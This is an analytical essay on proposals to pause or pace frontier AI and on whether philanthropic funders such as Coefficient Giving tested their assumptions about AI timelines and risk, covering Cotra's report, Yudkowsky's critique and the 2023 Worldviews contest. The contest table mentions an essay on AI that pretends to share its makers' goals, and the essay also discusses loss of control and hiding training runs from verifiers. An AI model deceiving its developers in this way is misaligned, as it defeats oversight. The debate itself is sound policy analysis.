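Rules in one country could backfire. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the third and fourth options lower the leading country's risk but raise the world's, because they slow the leader late in the race, when a reckless follower can catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and sometimes steal from them. In Gan's model, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start, which partly supports their argument. The disagreement is mostly about what happens later, and better evidence on how much Chinese developers copy could help settle it.

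In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, followed by agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but that a year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

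That argument is reasonable for alignment research, but it doesn't apply to verification, which Scher and Thiergart thought would take years to develop however clever the models were. Three years of work on chip monitoring, starting in 2023, would have been useful by the time Amodei changed his mind.

In his second essay, in November, Amodei repeated that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason would no longer apply if China were verifiably bound by the same agreement. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, verification research should be among his highest priorities. If not, the other two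 reasons matter more, and arguing from them would be clearer.

The proposals differ a great deal in what they would stop:

| Proposal | What stops | For how long | How others check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Until the dangers pass, perhaps decades | Chip counts, inspections and interviews |
| Plan A | Development beyond the level of top human experts | Five years | Chip counts and audited data centres |
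| Amodei's proposed law | Models that pass a danger threshold without better safety, and the use of a much more capable model to build its successors | Until safety improves, and 60 to 90 days at first for the second | Embedded evaluators and official or licensed testers |
| Anthropic's voluntary steps | Training of its next model, and the use of a new model to improve the next one | At least six weeks, and 14 days for the second | Mainly its own evaluators |

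Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the terms of Amodei's proposed law and reports that he prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing. He has a good reason, since computing is a poor measure of danger and MIRI's limit would ban training runs smaller than some carried out in 2025. But capability thresholds are harder to check across borders, because inspectors can count chips while the science of testing what a model can do is still young. The essay also proposes no values for the thresholds, so nobody can yet tell whether they would ever stop Anthropic.

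Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait, reported in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose. Some difference is fair, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals. Across all these steps, developers support short pauses that bind their competitors and don't stop their own sales. Critics in Congress want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence.

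Governments were less enthusiastic than the companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called Amodei's idea a "Cold War playbook". China's reaction is easy to understand, since Amodei wants to combine pacing with tighter limits on China's access to chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes. According to Fortune (2026), some experts prefer a deal like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. MIRI's draft takes that approach and would have America give up its lead, which makes it fairer to China but much less likely to win support in Washington.

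Neither company named a sum when it endorsed the letter. Anthropic did move dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and plans to add more than 100, but they will work on making its own models safer. The OpenAI Foundation is a more likely source of money for research on a pause. Its head of AI resilience, Wojciech Zaremba, signed the letter, and it plans $130 million in AI resilience grants, some of which could pay for chip monitoring or for plans to restart after a halt.

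Developers could also help without giving money. Scher and Thiergart's scheme depends on methods that nobody has tested in a working data centre against someone determined to cheat. A developer could lend researchers a few hundred chips, have its own engineers try to hide a training run on them, and let the researchers publish whether they found it.

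## Whether funders pay for tests of their own assumptions

A funder that expects dangerous AI within a few years, and thinks the companies building it will listen to advice, will value research on a pause differently from one that doubts both. Coefficient Giving bases its AI grants on four main assumptions:

- Powerful AI may come soon.
- It will grow out of current methods, so research on today's models will still apply to it.
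- The dangers that matter most are catastrophic misuse, such as engineered pandemics, and loss of control over AI systems.
- Working with frontier developers makes AI safer.

Coefficient Giving hedges on when transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will arrive. In 2025 it set up a team to plan for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of dates. The original case for its AI programme didn't depend on AI being close, or even likely to cause harm. In an interview for Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger recalled the reasoning as "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

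That reasoning makes the programme hard to overturn. If a 5% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify the spending, a study that cuts the estimate from 10% to 5% changes very little. A funder in that position can therefore pay sceptics with little risk to the programme.

### Yudkowsky's charge

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that Open Philanthropy's staff and their allies in Oxford expected powerful AI too late and put the chance of disaster too low, and that these beliefs controlled the money. He asked people who knew better to correct him. He has a stake in the answer, because he recalls Open Philanthropy's staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on views like these.

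His main example is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, which gave 2050 as the median date for transformative AI. Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system. Her estimates ranged from about 10²⁸ operations, based on the computing a human brain does while growing up, to about 10⁴¹, based on everything animal brains have done over evolution. She then estimated how fast better methods would reduce the requirement, how fast chips would improve and how fast budgets would grow. Her model assumes that transformative AI arrives when somebody can afford the computing.

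The other example is a report by Joe Carlsmith, who put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5% by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. Six steps that each look 60% likely multiply to under 5%. But if the first step makes the rest likelier, so that each of the other five has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 20%. Carlsmith's estimate had risen to double digits by 2025.

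Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computing needed every two to three and a half years, although she cited a measurement of 16 months for image recognition. Her assumption implies a reduction of between 3 and 8 times from 2020 to 2026. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed falls to a third each year, which implies a reduction of about 700 times. The two aren't quite the same quantity, since their estimate is about matching existing models and hers is about building something new. Still, she was probably much too cautious on this input, and the error is in the direction Yudkowsky claims.

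Her median date is harder to judge. Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky, pointed out that she had defined transformative AI as software that would speed up world economic growth tenfold, to 20–30% a year. Growth is still 2–3%, and Barnett's own median for that event is around 2045. Another commenter, titotal, objected that nobody can call these forecasts bad before the events happen. Yudkowsky also has a forecast pending, an even-odds bet he made in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030.

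The method has a weakness regardless of who turns out to be right. Daniel Kokotajlo remembers changing the inputs to ones he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, the numbers follow from intuition. Kokotajlo said that using the model had changed his intuitions, which is a fair defence of building it but not of relying on its median.

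### Did those beliefs control the money?

Yudkowsky said that tolerance of dissent inside Open Philanthropy would not be enough to change his mind. He wanted evidence that people with shorter timelines or greater fear had power over large sums before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

In the LessWrong thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (also on GreaterWrong), one person with some inside knowledge agreed that around 2020 OpenPhil's view was roughly a 30-year median timeline and a 10% chance of ruin. But a reply said that most of OpenPhil's AI safety money went to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than that, because staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios.

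The OpenAI grant supports this reply, because Open Philanthropy justified the $30 million partly by the chance of very powerful AI within 20 years. Yudkowsky would hardly consider the grant a success, though, and one grant can't show whether short timelines influenced most of the funding. Somebody could check by sorting the grants made before 2022 by whether they would still have made sense if very powerful AI were 30 years away.

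The charge against Oxford is weaker because in 2017 Toby Ord, a philosopher there, asked well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for human-level AI without seeing each other's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord's own was 2034.

Yudkowsky also objected to the reports' effect on public opinion. He compared the situation to a sinking ship on which one passenger shouts for the lifeboats while a better-dressed one announces a 10% chance of taking on water. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another member of the Oxford group, saw the reports as honest attempts to work things out in public. He thought it was of secondary importance that the people doing this worked for a big funder.

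Testing a funder's assumptions seems especially important because applicants also learn from its published numbers what to assume. Some of the relevant beliefs were never published. One commenter recalls a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy. They feared that openness would persuade others to build AI without persuading them that it was dangerous. That is a reasonable fear, but outsiders can't test a belief they don't know about. Someone suggested publishing a hash, a short code computed from a text, which lets the writer prove years later what the text said.

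### Sceptics, and the scope of "AI safety"

Other critics think that Coefficient worries too much, or about the wrong things. Some argue that there are at least five proposed routes to human-level AI and that its grants could help with only one. They would wait until scientists understand how such AI will work, when researchers might learn more from a $1 million grant than they would now from Moskovitz's whole fortune. They say that spending a hundred times more on the rule-based AI of thirty years ago would have taught researchers little about today's systems.

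Waiting makes sense only if there is a long gap between understanding how to build such AI and building it. Research on current models has also been useful without settling which route is right. Redwood Research, which Coefficient helped to start and gave $36 million in November 2025, was one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The sceptics' point is a better argument for spending some money on other routes than for waiting, but the 2025 call for proposals discouraged applications on new model designs.

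A different complaint concerns what counts as safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a simple definition: research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. Most AI safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice the field concentrates on catastrophes from future systems and treats work on bias, privacy, misinformation and the use of artists' work without consent as marginal.

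They think this matters because a field's boundaries affect who collaborates, who counts as an expert and whom politicians consult. They want funders and governments to judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits, and they want researchers who study social harms to work more with those who study catastrophic harms.

A funder could accept the broad definition and still spend all its money on catastrophic risks, if it thought those grants did the most good. Berger gave Smith this kind of reason for not spending more on American democracy, calling it "not as neglected" as other problems. The argument may hold for privacy and bias too, since universities study them far more than companies do. But a funder making it would have to compare the merits of the grants, because the definition doesn't determine which ones do the most good.

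Open Philanthropy had a team for comparing causes. Schukraft, a member of the team, described projects that compared its AI grants with its biosecurity grants, and described rough calculations across other areas. He said the results depended heavily on the assumptions used. Both of the causes he named are about catastrophes, and he didn't mention any comparison between preventing an AI catastrophe and preventing the harms that Harding and Kirk-Giannini list.

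### The 2023 essay contest

Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews prize contest was the clearest attempt by a funder to test its own assumptions. *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022) says that Open Philanthropy wanted to "continually test our arguments about AI". The contest partly replaced a larger one that ended with FTX's charitable fund.

In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for essays on either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe through loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. They defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost. The judges were anonymous Open Philanthropy employees, some from its global health side. Their own estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from 5% to 50% on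 the second. Two-thirds of the marks were for changing a judge's beliefs, and one-third for clarifying the concepts.

There were 135 entries. Open Philanthropy gave $225,000 to six of them:

| Prize | Winner | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Pope | Human evolution gives no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour |
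| $37,500 | Wheaton | AI that pretends to share its makers' goals is less than 1% likely by default |
| $37,500 | Freitas-Groff | Comparable past events give a starting estimate of the risk |
| $25,000 | Cohen | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Bates | Allowing for uncertainty at each step makes the risk look smaller |

All six winners were more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy. The judges didn't endorse every argument, and Schukraft (2023) wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

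Readers disagreed about the essay by Halperin and colleagues, in which they argued that people who expected either great wealth or extinction would save less, so interest rates would be high, but rates were not high. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal and regretted not entering it in the contest. Barnett pointed out that hopes of high returns could make people save more, which would push rates down. Ted Sanders, another entrant, defended the essay on the grounds that investors have strong reasons to be right, though they had recently mispriced chip companies.

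The result of the Bates essay depends partly on how forecasts are averaged. Suppose three people put a risk at 1%, 10% and 50%. The ordinary average is about 20%. Bates instead multiplied the odds together and took a root, which in this example gives about 9%. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, thought the headline figure should have been the essay's ordinary average, 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla answered that Bates's method has a better record in forecasting, and that the real mistake was treating the steps towards catastrophe as independent. Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Carlsmith.

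Two days after Open Philanthropy's contest opened, the philosopher David Thorstad asked for outside judges. He thought a prize panel should include at most one or two of the funder's people, with the rest chosen for expertise. Others replied that the aim was to inform Open Philanthropy, and only its staff knew what had informed them. Thorstad answered that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling may not be the same as compelling arguments.

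Schukraft admitted that he worried about groupthink, and that judges could miss an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview because they didn't know its conventions. A panel of insiders is good at identifying the objections that insiders respect, but it will miss the fact that they respect the wrong ones, if they do.

### What happened to the sceptics' forecasts

Open Philanthropy called a 2022 tournament the best recent challenge to its views on AI and gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 prize for it. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included experts and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate prediction. Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for the tournament, but that December it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later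 research.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, so accuracy on short-term questions doesn't settle which group to trust about extinction.

The superforecasters did badly on AI itself. They expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4, which came out five months after the tournament, cost more than $100 million. Cotra's 2020 report had predicted a $1 billion run in 2025. The superforecasters gave AI about a 5% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano had given it 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard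 that year.

The challenge that Open Philanthropy most admired was less accurate about AI progress than Open Philanthropy's own report. Yudkowsky suspected that the forecasters had sensed what the funder wanted to hear. One reply was that forecasters who leaned towards Open Philanthropy's views would have predicted much faster progress than they did. A simpler explanation is that the superforecasters, like most of the world, underestimated AI in the 2020s.

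### What changed in grantmaking

In the thread under *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, forum user Chris Leong asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft said the winning entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". Another reader asked which essays had changed which estimates, but the announcement doesn't include that information. A third worried that Open Philanthropy seemed to be growing less concerned just as the problem was becoming urgent.

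Coefficient's AI commitments have more than doubled each year since 2024, and its new team plans for AI arriving very soon. If the winners had persuaded Coefficient, those commitments should have shrunk or moved towards slower-acting work. The head of its AI safety work explains the change by citing faster progress in AI, coding agents, the revenue of frontier companies and personal experience of using AI, but doesn't mention essays. They add that the people who took short timelines seriously "are looking increasingly correct". In *A personal letter on transformative AI* (2026), a Coefficient employee who had worked on AI risk for a couple of years wrote that the prospect of transformative AI had only started to feel real in the previous few months.

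Coefficient deserves some credit for changing its mind when the evidence changed. But this also means that events tested its beliefs more than anything it paid for did. The prizes cost $300,000, less than 0.2% of what it committed to AI safety in 2024.

Coefficient funds a more substantial test of its assumptions through Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It has recommended $68 million for Epoch over three years, about $23 million a year. If AI progress stalled, Epoch's data would be among the first to show it, which would be awkward for a funder planning for short timelines. Epoch's work also helps everyone else, so most of the money isn't a test of Coefficient's assumptions, but the funding is still far more than a token amount.

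### Why the remaining gaps exist

Philanthropic funders have paid for tests of how soon powerful AI will come and how dangerous it will be. They have paid less to test whether current methods lead to it. There is little sign that they have paid to test whether catastrophes deserve priority over present harms or whether working with developers helps, and neither contest question covered these two issues.

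Self-interest does not explain the funded tests well. A low estimate of the risk weakens the case for a grantmaker's own job, yet Open Philanthropy gave prizes to six essays that supported lower estimates. Yudkowsky replies that it was predictable which way the winning essays would lean. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, argued for shorter timelines in an essay that didn't win, and Coefficient has since moved to shorter timelines too. Agreeing that it worried too much would have done Open Philanthropy little harm, for the reason Berger gave, whereas agreeing with Yudkowsky could have meant breaking with the developers. That is a possible motive, but a simpler explanation is that the judges rewarded the kinds of arguments they already knew how to evaluate.

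Some questions are missing for good reasons. Comparing bias with extinction requires value judgements that no study can settle, and research on an unknown kind of AI has no system to examine. These reasons don't explain the absence of questions about developers, since an essay question on whether cooperation has made AI safer would have been no harder to write or judge than the two that Open Philanthropy chose.

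Shared belief best explains the narrow scope and the choice of judges. It can't be separated from interest as an explanation for cooperation with developers. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky wrote that the technical advisers he had spoken to most, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were close friends, and he warned of the risk of relying on them too heavily. They helped him see early that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, might advance very quickly, and they were closer to the truth on that than the superforecasters. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic. Their forecasting record is a good reason to trust them about the pace of AI, but not about whether Anthropic should exist.
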